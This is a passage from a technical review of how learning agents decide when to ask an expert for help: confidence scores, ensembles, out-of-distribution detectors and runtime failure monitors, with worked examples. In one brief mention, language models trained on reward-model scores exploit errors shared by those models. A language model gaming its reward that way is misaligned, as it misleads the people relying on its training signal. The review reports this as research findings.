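| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 9.2 | 83.3% | 42.5 | 52.0 | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 16.7 | 84.2% | 59.9 | 61.4 | 2.2% |

Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error of the 15 models, yet its confidence score was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The two Llama models differed greatly in calibration but ranked their answers about equally well. The gains from abstaining need careful interpretation, because any model with a negative total can reach zero by never answering. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain is more impressive because it started slightly above zero. GPT-4o gained little, partly because the 20 questions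 used to choose its threshold contained few of its mistakes. With a threshold chosen from half of all the questions, it reached 66.1 points.

The highest logit predicted errors less well than the highest probability for most of the stronger models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the logit's AUROC was 67.4%, compared with 83.3% for the probability. The information that softmax discards may help detect unfamiliar images, but here it mostly made errors harder to predict.

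How well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones also depended on the type of question. Averaged over all the models, the AUROC was only 57.9% on the ambiguous pronouns, although accuracy there was no worse than elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues suggest that these questions are designed as traps, so a model that falls into one may be as confident as a model that avoids it. The two strongest models still reached AUROCs of 75.8% and 78.3% on these questions.

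This method is easy to apply to multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one letter. In a longer answer, each *token* (a word or piece of a word) has its own probability, and the product of these probabilities falls as the answer gets longer. For twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the product is only 0.36, even if the answer is correct. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping found that the probability of a whole answer often correlates with its correctness, but that this depends on the task, the model and the method of generating text. Booking a flight adds another difficulty, because the agent must combine its doubt over many answers and actions.

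### What an action probability means

Probability-based methods assume that a network's probabilities reflect what it has learned about which action is right. Whether they do depends on how the network was trained.

A classifier normally learns by minimizing the *cross-entropy* loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. Suppose that, for a certain kind of image, "cat" is correct 70% of the time and "dog" 30%. If the network assigns "cat" a probability of p, its average loss is

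−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The loss thus rewards honest probabilities, at least on the training distribution. Language models start out the same way, as predictors of the next token. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, report that they are typically well calibrated at that stage but often become overconfident in post-training, the further training that adapts them to human preferences and to particular tasks. Plaut and colleagues' results fit this account, although they tested only models that had been through such training.

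Reinforcement learning rewards returns instead of honest probabilities. Suppose two actions lead to returns of 7.0 and 6.9. A novice that takes the better one with probability p can expect

7.0p + 6.9(1 − p) = 6.9 + 0.1p,

which is highest at p = 1. Training therefore pushes the novice toward certainty even when the choice hardly matters. It does so even if both actions are bad, or if the reward in training favored the wrong goal. A novice can run to the wall with a probability near 1 because running to the wall always paid, which fits Trinh and colleagues' observation that theirs rarely asked when it met the coin.

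Many PPO implementations add an entropy bonus so that the novice keeps trying different actions. If the bonus is β times the entropy, the best action probabilities for a single decision are proportional to exp(return / β). The novice in the example takes the better action 73% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.995% of the time with β = 0.01. The estimated returns are the same, so the difference in apparent confidence comes entirely from a training setting.

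The entropy bonus also explains the even probabilities at a fork with two equally good routes, where the novice needs no help. *Importance advising*, a method in which one agent decides when to give another advice, uses a different quantity. As *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes it, the adviser estimates the return of each action in the current state and computes

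importance = highest estimated return − lowest estimated return.

The method gives advice only if a state's importance, meaning how much the choice of action affects the expected return, exceeds a threshold. On an open stretch of a CoinRun level, walking and jumping may be equally good, so the importance is low even if the agent's probabilities are evenly spread. The importance is high at the edge of a pit. Calculating it requires a separate return estimate for each action, which PPO's critic does not provide, and those estimates can be wrong.

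Some evidence supports using action probabilities. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) used a policy's entropy to detect states unlike those in training, in environments generated by a program. They found it highly competitive with dedicated anomaly detectors. This shows that policies can become less certain in unfamiliar states, but not that their entropy is high where help would be useful enough to justify asking. Danesh and colleagues suspect that a novice trained only to act alone learns little about its own uncertainty that a coordination policy can easily extract.

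### Confidence far from the training data

These methods also assume that doubt increases, or at least does not disappear, when the situation changes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network violates this assumption. A *ReLU* is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The argument runs as follows:

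1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. Take any input and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions and a line cannot leave one and return to it, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
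3. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two rates are exactly equal, the logit with the highest rate pulls away from all the others.
4. The gap between the logits grows without limit, so the highest probability approaches 1.

Suppose the logits of two labels grow by 0.3 and 0.1 for each unit of α. At α = 10 the gap is 2 and the highest probability is 0.88. At α = 50 the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995, although the network has never seen anything like this input. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays the effect, because the gap still grows. Using the log-sum-exp doesn't prevent this either if the highest logit grows, because the log-sum-exp grows with it.

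The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested real networks on images of random noise. They multiplied each image by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three others. After they clipped the pixels to the permitted range, all four networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

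But these images were extreme cases. The digit network's average confidence was 99% on digits but only 46% on ordinary noise and 65% on pictures of clothing. It was 82% on handwritten letters, which look more like digits, though the network could not possibly label them correctly.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that confidence more often falls on unfamiliar images and text. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs tended toward a constant prediction, close to the best one a network could make without using the input. With ten equally common labels, that prediction gives each label a probability of 10%, so confidence falls.

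Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a trained network's weights respond to the patterns found in training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and in a trained network these add up to roughly the best constant guess. The finding is consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem because Hein and colleagues made the input larger, which strengthens the signal, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed its pattern. They also found exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to fool the network.

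The number of input values seems to matter too. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that softmax confidence is unreliable when inputs consist of only a few numbers, but moderately good at detecting unfamiliar images. It may therefore be unreliable for robots that act on a short list of positions and speeds, where an unusual value can lie far outside the range seen in training.

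Returning to a constant guess also doesn't guarantee doubt. Suppose a novice learns to drive by imitating a person who steers straight ahead 90% of the time. On a strange road, it could become more confident, because its best constant guess is "straight ahead" with a probability of 0.9. Kang and colleagues made the constant guess cautious by training classifiers to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on it will abstain. The researchers report good results on unfamiliar images.

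Hein et al. and Kang et al. studied inputs that differ visibly from the training data, and neither group tested policies trained by reinforcement learning. When only the coin has moved in CoinRun, no part of the input is extreme, so there is no obvious reason for the network's signal to shrink.

### Ensembles

The main fix uses the estimate of epistemic uncertainty mentioned earlier, the disagreement between several trained networks, together called an *ensemble*. The novice asks for help when the networks disagree. They start from different random weights and are often trained on different samples of the data. They should agree where the training data determine the answer, but may give different answers elsewhere.

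*EnsembleDAgger* (2018) applies this idea to imitation learning, in which a novice learns to copy an expert's actions. The actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles. If K networks propose the actions a₁ to a_K, then, in the notation of *CubeDAgger* (2025), a later method that builds on it, the novice's action and its doubt are

ā = (1/K) Σ aₖ and σ = √((1/K) Σ (aₖ − ā)²).

EnsembleDAgger lets the novice act only if σ, the standard deviation of the networks' proposed actions, is below a threshold. Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 degrees. The average is 10 and σ is about 0.6, so the novice acts. If they propose 30, −28, 25, −30 and 3 degrees, the average is 0 and σ is about 25, so the expert acts instead. Some networks may be steering left around an obstacle and others right, in which case the average would steer straight into it. EnsembleDAgger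 also requires the novice's action to be close to the expert's. This makes training safer but saves the expert no effort, because the expert must supply an action at every step.

For actions with separate probabilities, a standard measure of disagreement is

entropy of the members' average probabilities − average entropy of the members.

Suppose two members of an ensemble both give heads and tails a probability of 0.5. Their average has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each member, so the disagreement is zero. If one member is certain of heads and the other of tails, their average is still 0.5 each, but each member has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. A single network's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 don't distinguish these two cases. An ensemble can therefore avoid useless requests about a fair coin toss, while a rule based on one network's probabilities cannot.

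Disagreement over actions can still be misleading at a fork with two equally good corridors, because reinforcement learning may make one member certain of the left corridor and another certain of the right. Comparing the members' predicted returns avoids this problem, since both corridors lead to the same return. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes this approach. Each member predicts a distribution of possible returns. The spread within one member's distribution reflects chance, while the distance between the members' distributions reflects lack of knowledge. The system considers only the action that the agent is about to carry out when deciding whether to take advice.

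An ensemble of ten full networks needs about ten times the computation of one, both in training and at every decision. The driving agent reduces this by giving its ensemble members a shared *encoder*, the part of the network that turns the input into features, and separate final layers. *Dropout* avoids training additional networks by switching off random units in a single network and measuring how much the output changes. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) runs its network 100 times per state with dropout to decide whether the agent can safely reuse advice it has already received. That could be too slow for a robot that makes many decisions per second.

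A more basic limit is that disagreement reveals only the errors that members do not share. Suppose each member's estimate is off by a shared amount b plus an independent error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of K members is

b² + σ²/K.

If b = 2 and σ = 3, the expected squared error is 13 with one network and 5 with nine, but it cannot fall below 4 however many networks are added. Disagreement among the networks reflects only σ, so an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake appears perfectly certain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, training on it converges to the policy favored by the average reward model, including any bias the members share.

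Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models worked better than single ones, especially when the members were pretrained separately instead of differing only in the final stage of training. But the members still made similar errors, and language models trained on their scores exploited these shared errors. Models trained separately can make the same mistakes if they use the same data and the same kind of network.

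Goal misgeneralization is likely to produce shared mistakes of this kind. Every member of a CoinRun ensemble would train only on levels with the coin at the far wall, and if training leads one network to learn "go right", it will probably lead the others to learn it too. The members would then all agree on running past the coin when it is moved. A shared encoder makes this more likely, because if its features leave out the coin, no member has information about the coin that could lead it to disagree.

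## Asking when the input looks unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares the current input with the training inputs. Unlike a confidence score, it could trigger a request for help even when the novice, or every member of an ensemble, is confidently wrong. The designer needs inputs from the novice's training environment, but not labels, an expert or examples of unfamiliar inputs.

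### Deep SVDD

Trinh and colleagues and Danesh and colleagues both use Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification*. The method trains a network to send all familiar inputs close to a single point. An input that lands far from this point counts as unfamiliar. It works as follows:

1. Choose a neural network φ that turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x). Ruff and colleagues used 32 numbers for images of handwritten digits and 128 for small color photographs.
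2. Before this training starts, run the network on a sample of familiar inputs and average the outputs. The average becomes the center c, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Adjust the network's weights W to minimize, over the n training inputs,

   (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖².

The first term is the average squared distance from the center. The second penalizes the sum of the squared weights of all layers, with strength λ, to keep the weights small.
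4. The novelty score of a new input is its squared distance from the center: s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖².

Suppose the center is (1, 1). A familiar input that lands at (1.1, 0.9) scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while an input that lands at (2, −1) scores 1 + 4 = 5. As with confidence scores, the designer can set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on familiar inputs, but now the novice asks for help when the score is above the threshold.

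To map many different inputs to one point, the network has to rely on what they have in common. Ruff and colleagues expect an anomalous input to lack these common features and therefore to be mapped elsewhere. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs that the network could learn to map away from that point.

A network can also satisfy the objective perfectly by ignoring its input and always outputting c. Every distance and score is then zero, so the novice never asks. Ruff and colleagues call this *hypersphere collapse* and prove that it can happen in several ways. If the center is trainable, training can set all the weights to zero and move the center to the resulting output. The center must therefore stay fixed, at a point other than the output of the all-zero network. If the layers contain *bias terms*, constants added regardless of the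 input, training can set a layer's weights to zero and use the constants to produce c. Ruff and colleagues therefore remove all bias terms. Finally, a unit whose output cannot exceed 1 can stay almost exactly at 1 for every input if its weights are large enough, and it then acts as a constant for the next layer. Unbounded units such as ReLUs avoid this.

These precautions have drawbacks. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that a network without bias terms may learn poorer features. It keeps the bias terms and prevents collapse by injecting noise or adding a classification task. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as a weakness of the method, and adds that a center chosen by rule of thumb may not be the best one. Full collapse is easy to notice because all scores are the same, but a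 network that has discarded only some distinctions still produces varied scores, even though it may have lost the distinction needed to recognize unfamiliar inputs.

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by treating one class of images as familiar and nine others as unfamiliar. Averaged over the ten possible choices of familiar class, its AUROC was 94.8% for handwritten digits, against 91.3% for the older SVDD, which uses a fixed mathematical transformation instead of a trained network. For color photographs, both methods averaged 64.8%, although the older one had a small advantage from tuning on some test images. With birds as the familiar class, Deep SVDD reached only 50.8%, which is hardly better than guessing. On photographs of trucks, it did worse than a simple density estimate. Ruff and colleagues note that these photographs mostly show street below and sky above, a global pattern that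 a network built to find local features may not capture well.

### Densities and distances

A density model estimates p(x) and flags inputs for which it is low. Deep SVDD produces only a distance, which can't be interpreted as a probability. The older SVDD is more closely linked to density because, with a common choice of transformation and enough data, its boundary encloses the region where the density exceeds a certain level. Ruff and colleagues prove no such result for the deep version. This matters because, as *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows, the region around the center can contain large holes where no familiar input lands, and an unfamiliar input that lands in a hole still gets a low anomaly score.

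Other detectors measure distances between features that a network has already learned for another purpose. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f is the list of features, μ their average over the training data and Σ their covariance matrix. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and only 0.25 in the second. Both this distance and Deep SVDD measure from a single center, which suits one compact cluster of familiar inputs. A nearest-neighbor distance, measured from the closest training examples, can cope with several clusters but has to store the examples.

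### What the detector receives

The designer also has to choose the detector's input, x. *YRC-Bench* (2025) describes the software behind Danesh and colleagues' benchmark, which can apply Deep SVDD to the raw observation, the novice's hidden features, the novice's action probabilities, or combinations of these.

| Input to the detector | What it can reveal | What it can miss or flag needlessly |
|---|---|---|
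| Raw observation | Any visible change | Misses small objects; flags harmless changes such as new wallpaper |
| Hidden features | Changes in what the novice computes | Misses anything the novice has learned to ignore |
| Action probabilities | Unusual reactions, including unusual confidence | Misses anything that leaves the reaction unchanged |

The novice computes its hidden features from the observation and its probabilities from the hidden features. Information lost at one stage cannot be recovered at the next, so the raw observation contains the most information, but it also contains the most distractions. A coin that covers 20 pixels of a 64 × 64 frame makes up about half a percent of the image, while the background changes from level to level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is why a moved coin is hard to detect in raw images.

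Hidden features filter out some distractions. If wallpaper never affected the reward, training did not push the novice to represent it, so a detector that uses the novice's features will probably not respond to new wallpaper. But in CoinRun training, the coin did not matter separately from the wall either, so the same filtering can remove the coin. Choosing a different layer is not enough to filter out the wallpaper and keep the coin, because both were equally irrelevant in training.

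A detector that receives action probabilities uses the same numbers as a confidence score but compares them with those from training. If a novice was never more than 60% sure of moving left in training and is now 99% sure, its confidence score is high, but the detector could flag the probabilities as unlike any in training. Neither method can detect the moved coin if the novice runs past it with its usual probabilities.

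### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of familiar inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of requests that concern an unfamiliar input is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

About 85% of the requests are therefore false alarms, even though the detector classifies most familiar and most unfamiliar inputs correctly. For half of the requests to be warranted, the share of familiar inputs it flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, regardless of how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

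The same detector is much more useful when the environment changes. If 30% of inputs are unfamiliar, about 89% of its requests for help are warranted. False alarms are mainly a problem during ordinary operation, when the agent needs little help.

An agent also makes many decisions per task. A threshold at the 95th percentile of familiar scores produces false alarms on 5% of familiar steps, or an average of ten needless requests in a familiar episode of 200 steps. With the earlier example's penalty of 2 per request and reward of 10 for success, these requests subtract 20, twice the reward. For 99% of such episodes to have no false alarms, the rate per step would have to be about 0.005% if steps were independent, and a threshold that strict would miss many real changes.

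Consecutive frames look almost the same, so they usually get similar scores, and false alarms come in bursts. The average is still ten per episode, but one episode may have a hundred false alarms and the other nine none. Bursts are easier on an expert who takes over once and stays in charge until the burst ends. But the similarity between frames makes the threshold harder to set, because 1,000 frames from five episodes carry much less information about normal variation than 1,000 frames each from a different episode.

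### Faults that no single frame shows

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) distinguishes *sensory* anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from *semantic* anomalies, which change how the environment behaves. Stronger gravity is a semantic anomaly that can be hard to detect, because the agent may have seen a falling object in every position before, just not moving this fast. A camera delay can be equally hard to detect, because each delayed frame is a real frame from a few steps earlier.

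A detector can catch such changes by examining *transitions*, each consisting of a state, the agent's action and the next state. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains several networks to predict the next state. Each network samples several predictions, and the novelty score is the smallest error among them, so the score is high only if the actual next state is far from every prediction.

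Nasvytis and colleagues argue that the usual tests had made detection too easy. Most researchers added noise that was independent from one step to the next, or made a lasting change such as altered gravity, and then judged each step separately. But dust on a robot's camera distorts every frame in a similar way. Errors of +1, +1, +1, +1 are the same size as errors of +1, −1, +1, −1, so a method that uses only the size of each error cannot distinguish the two patterns.

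They therefore trained agents in environments with independent noise, then made the noise correlated over time at some point in each test episode, without changing its strength. PEDM averaged an AUROC of 59% when the noise affected the observations and 57% when it affected the state itself. Their own detector, DEXTER, did better in 28 of the 30 settings. DEXTER takes the last ten steps, computes 794 statistics for each number in the state, and passes them to an *isolation forest*, which splits the data at random and treats an example as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest.

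Nasvytis and colleagues also accumulate the evidence from many steps with a classical method called CUSUM. If Aₜ is the novelty score at step t and Ā its average on familiar data, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā).

Suppose the score normally averages 0.5 and a fault raises it to 0.6. No single step looks remarkable, but the total excess grows by 0.1 per step and passes a threshold of 2 after about 20 steps. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of familiar episodes, rather than 1% of steps, cause an alarm.

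*DEEDEE* replaces the 794 statistics with two. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), who developed it, use the average of the last ten values and the similarity of the latest value to the other nine:

similarity = s × exp(−Σ (x_latest − xᵢ)² / σ²),

where s and σ are settings. The table averages the AUROCs they report for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a robot arm. The fourth column covers only the arm, with severe disturbances of its actions or of the forces on it.

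| Detector | Correlated noise in observations | Correlated noise in the state | Four severe disturbances | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 62.2% | 56.9% | 97.5% | 4 minutes |
| DEXTER | 80.6% | 69.7% | 66.5% | 20 minutes |
| DEEDEE | 85.5% | 79.1% | 66.8% | 2 seconds |

Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why DEEDEE detects correlated noise although neither of its statistics measures correlation. The reason is probably that correlated errors move its average further from the normal value. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the average of ten errors with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If each error instead has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, they hardly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average is about 0.92. However, reordering the first nine values in a window changes neither statistic, so DEEDEE can fail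 to distinguish a smooth rise from an erratic one within that window.

PEDM's strong results in the fourth column show that no detector is best for all faults. A large disturbance makes a single transition implausible, and a method that needs ten steps of history dilutes this evidence.

### Detecting a fault or detecting the time

A detector's score can rise during an episode even if nothing goes wrong, for example because a lander near the ground is harder to predict than one in free flight. If the fault always begins partway through an episode and researchers compare scores before and after it, the detector can appear to work merely because its score rises with time.

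In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured how much this matters by running eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of faults. For each faulty episode, they also ran a fault-free twin from the same starting conditions and compared the two at the same steps. A detector based on how quickly similar trajectories drift apart had an AUROC of 90% when comparing steps before and after the fault, but only 54% in the matched comparison. PEDM fell from 93.5% to 87.4% and was still the best. Nasvytis and colleagues and Aljaafari and colleagues both compared steps before and after the change, so their figures may include some of this error.

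Delayed observations and a change in dynamics that affected only one of the lander's four actions were harder to detect, with the best detector for each reaching an AUROC of only 70% and 64%, respectively. A high AUROC also did not ensure a timely alarm. When the lander's movements were scaled up, PEDM had an AUROC of 93%, but its first alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score it had produced on separate familiar data, and few faulty steps scored above it.

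The same researchers later tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a detector called ACTI. One of its networks predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the current state from the next state and action. ACTI takes the difference between their log-likelihoods, measures how far it is from its normal value at that time step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. The table shows selected results for the four faults that the researchers could test in every environment.

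| Detector | AUROC, matched by time | False alarm rate when 95% of faulty steps are flagged | Steps from fault to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 95.8% | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 91.7% | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement about the next state | 86.4% | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the state | 82.7% | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Kernel density estimate of the state | 71.5% | 60.8% | 47.2 |

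The delays are based on a higher threshold, which produces false alarms on only about 5% of fault-free steps. Even with ACTI, a threshold that flags 95% of faulty steps would cause about 26 false alarms in a fault-free episode of 200 steps.

Mittag and colleagues recommend dropping ACTI's backward-looking network, because a version with only the forward prediction had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps earlier. Much of the benefit came from averaging over time. At medium severity, extending the average from 1 step to 20 raised the AUROC from 92.9% to 96.9% but delayed the alarm from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Comparing each score with the normal value for its time step also helped, but this requires episodes that follow a similar schedule, which a household robot that runs all day doesn't have.

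These figures may overstate how well the detectors work. In three of the four faults, the researchers altered the recorded observations after the episode, so the agent never reacted to the fault. They also graded severity by how much the data changed, which does not show whether the agent needed help.

### Unfamiliar is not incompetent, familiar is not competent

Asking for help in unfamiliar situations assumes that the novice fails in them and copes in familiar ones. Both assumptions are doubtful for robots. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that recent robot policies often handle brief, mildly unfamiliar situations, especially after training on large datasets. Its method therefore treats several unfamiliar observations in a row as a sign of failure, because errors can then build up until the robot cannot recover. The method also checks for uncertainty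 in the robot's choice of action.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested how well novelty predicts failure. In one test, a robot policy succeeded in 40.3% of attempts, and five OOD detectors had to distinguish the failures from the successes. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures and the share of successes classified correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The detectors scored between 53.5% and 64.2% on tasks the study counts as seen, and between 55.1% and 70.4% on unseen ones. In two tests on a real robot, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 63.0% and 77.9%. Novelty therefore helps predict failure, but only weakly in most of these tests.

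A monitor can also make the opposite error and miss a failure that looks normal. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic behavior, which a monitor should catch as quickly as possible, from failures in which the robot acts consistently but makes no progress. A robot that keeps pulling at a jammed drawer may see only familiar frames and make familiar movements. To detect this kind of failure, the monitor has to watch the robot for longer and needs some measure of progress, which a novelty score does not provide.

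Asking for help in a new kind of situation may be a sensible precaution even if the novice would probably have succeeded, because its competence there is untested. Novelty is a good reason to ask when mistakes are serious and help is easy to get. It does not flag failures in familiar situations, though, and it is a poor reason to interrupt an expert when the change is irrelevant to the task, such as new wallpaper.

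### When foreign images look more likely

A novelty score also works only if its measure of similarity matches what matters for the task. Li and colleagues showed how features learned for classification can fail to meet this condition, and a model of the whole image can fail too. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes the exact density of an image. Its training data was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared new photographs from this collection with pictures of house numbers.

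The densities are given in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference of 1.075 amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph, even though it was trained on photographs. A rule that flags low-density images would have flagged the photographs first. The same happened when a model trained on pictures of clothing received handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density than the house numbers.

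This can happen even in a simple model of 3,072 independent numbers, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest where all the numbers are 0, but the squares of a typical draw add up to about 3,072, which makes its density lower by a factor of about e¹⁵³⁶. If 0 stands for medium gray, a uniformly gray image has a far higher density than any image the model would realistically produce. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they lie closer to this peak. Nalisnick and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model likewise traces the effect to the averages and variances of the data and the curvature of the model's density. An agent whose broken camera shows plain gray could therefore receive a reassuring score.

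One remedy is to flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. ACTI's score is similarly two-sided, counting deviations from the normal value in either direction. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, it had an AUROC of 92.2%, while the versions that counted only one direction reached 49.1% and 54.8%. A two-sided density score would catch the house numbers, but it would still miss an unfamiliar image whose density happened to be normal. Nalisnick and colleagues advised against relying on density as a novelty score until researchers understand its behavior better.

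### Whether a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when OOD detection is possible in principle. They call a problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, will very probably come close to the best achievable result for every distribution under consideration. They derive a condition that any learnable problem must meet, and prove that several kinds of problems fail it.

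Unfamiliar inputs are especially hard to detect when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one case, most inputs in use are unfamiliar ones between 0.8 and 1, so the detector should flag that range. In another, the unfamiliar inputs lie between 0 and 0.2 instead. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which range to flag.

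Fang and colleagues point out that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, question the standard of *uniform* learnability, which requires one amount of data to suffice for every case. They show that several negative results become positive under *non-uniform* learnability, which lets the amount depend on the case, and provide algorithms for the learnable cases.

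Suppose familiar inputs again fill the range from 0 to 1, but a gap now separates them from unfamiliar ones. A detector can accept everything within a small distance of a training example and reduce that distance as examples accumulate. This eventually works for a gap of any width, but narrower gaps require more examples, so no single number of examples is enough for all gaps. The non-uniform result is therefore of limited use to a designer who does not know how closely the unfamiliar inputs will resemble the familiar ones, and so cannot tell when the detector has enough examples. In CoinRun, the gap between a training level and a level with a moved coin may be only a few pixels.

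## Learning by reinforcement when to ask

A coordination policy trained by reinforcement learning tries both asking and not asking during training and gradually favors whichever earns more reward, so it can learn only from what happens in training. It needs no measure of doubt or unfamiliarity, and no threshold.

### Asking as an action

From the coordination policy's point of view, the novice and the expert are part of the environment, and its only two actions are "novice acts" and "expert acts". Let s be the current state, d whoever acted last, x whoever acts now, and a the action that x takes. The reward for the step is

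r = R(s, a) − c × 1{x = expert} − k × 1{x ≠ d},

where R is the task's own reward, c is the help cost and k is the cost of switching control. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The software of duo-ai uses this formula, with c and k as multiples of a base penalty that the user chooses.

Each choice also affects what happens later. The *Bellman equations* express this by defining the value of a choice in terms of the value of the next state, s′:

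Q(s, d, x) = E[R(s, a) + γ V(s′, x)] − c × 1{x = expert} − k × 1{x ≠ d}

V(s, d) = the larger of Q(s, d, novice) and Q(s, d, expert).

The discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The novice should ask when Q(s, d, expert) is larger than Q(s, d, novice). This is the ideal rule, extended to account for later requests and switching costs.

Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor in ten steps, with a ledge at the last one. It gets a reward of 10 for success and 0 for a fall. At the ledge, the novice falls 40% of the time and the expert 5%. Each request for help subtracts 1 from the reward, switching between novice and expert carries no penalty, and the discount factor γ is 1.

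| Policy | Chance of success | Average number of requests | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 60% | 0 | 6 |
| Always ask | 95% | 10 | −0.5 |
| Ask at random half the time | 77.5% | 5 | 2.75 |
| Ask only at the ledge | 95% | 1 | 8.5 |

Solving the Bellman equations backwards gives the best policy. At the ledge, the expected return is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 if the novice asks the expert and 6 if it doesn't, so it should ask. One step earlier, the novice can still expect 8.5 if it walks on and asks at the ledge, but only 7.5 if it also asks now. The same holds for every earlier step.

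A switching cost can make it worthwhile to keep the expert in charge for longer. If there is a second ledge at step 8 and each switch costs 1, the expert should handle both ledges. The expert should also stay in charge for the safe step between them, because that costs 1, while giving control back and asking again costs 2.

The calculation accounts for stakes and timing without any extra rule. If the reward for success were only 2, help at the ledge would raise the expected reward by 0.7, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the novice should walk on alone. Its action probabilities and the picture of the ledge might be the same in both cases, and then its confidence and novelty scores would be the same too. A designer can add stakes to those methods by hand, as in the general version of Chow's rule, but with reinforcement learning the agent learns them from the outcomes.

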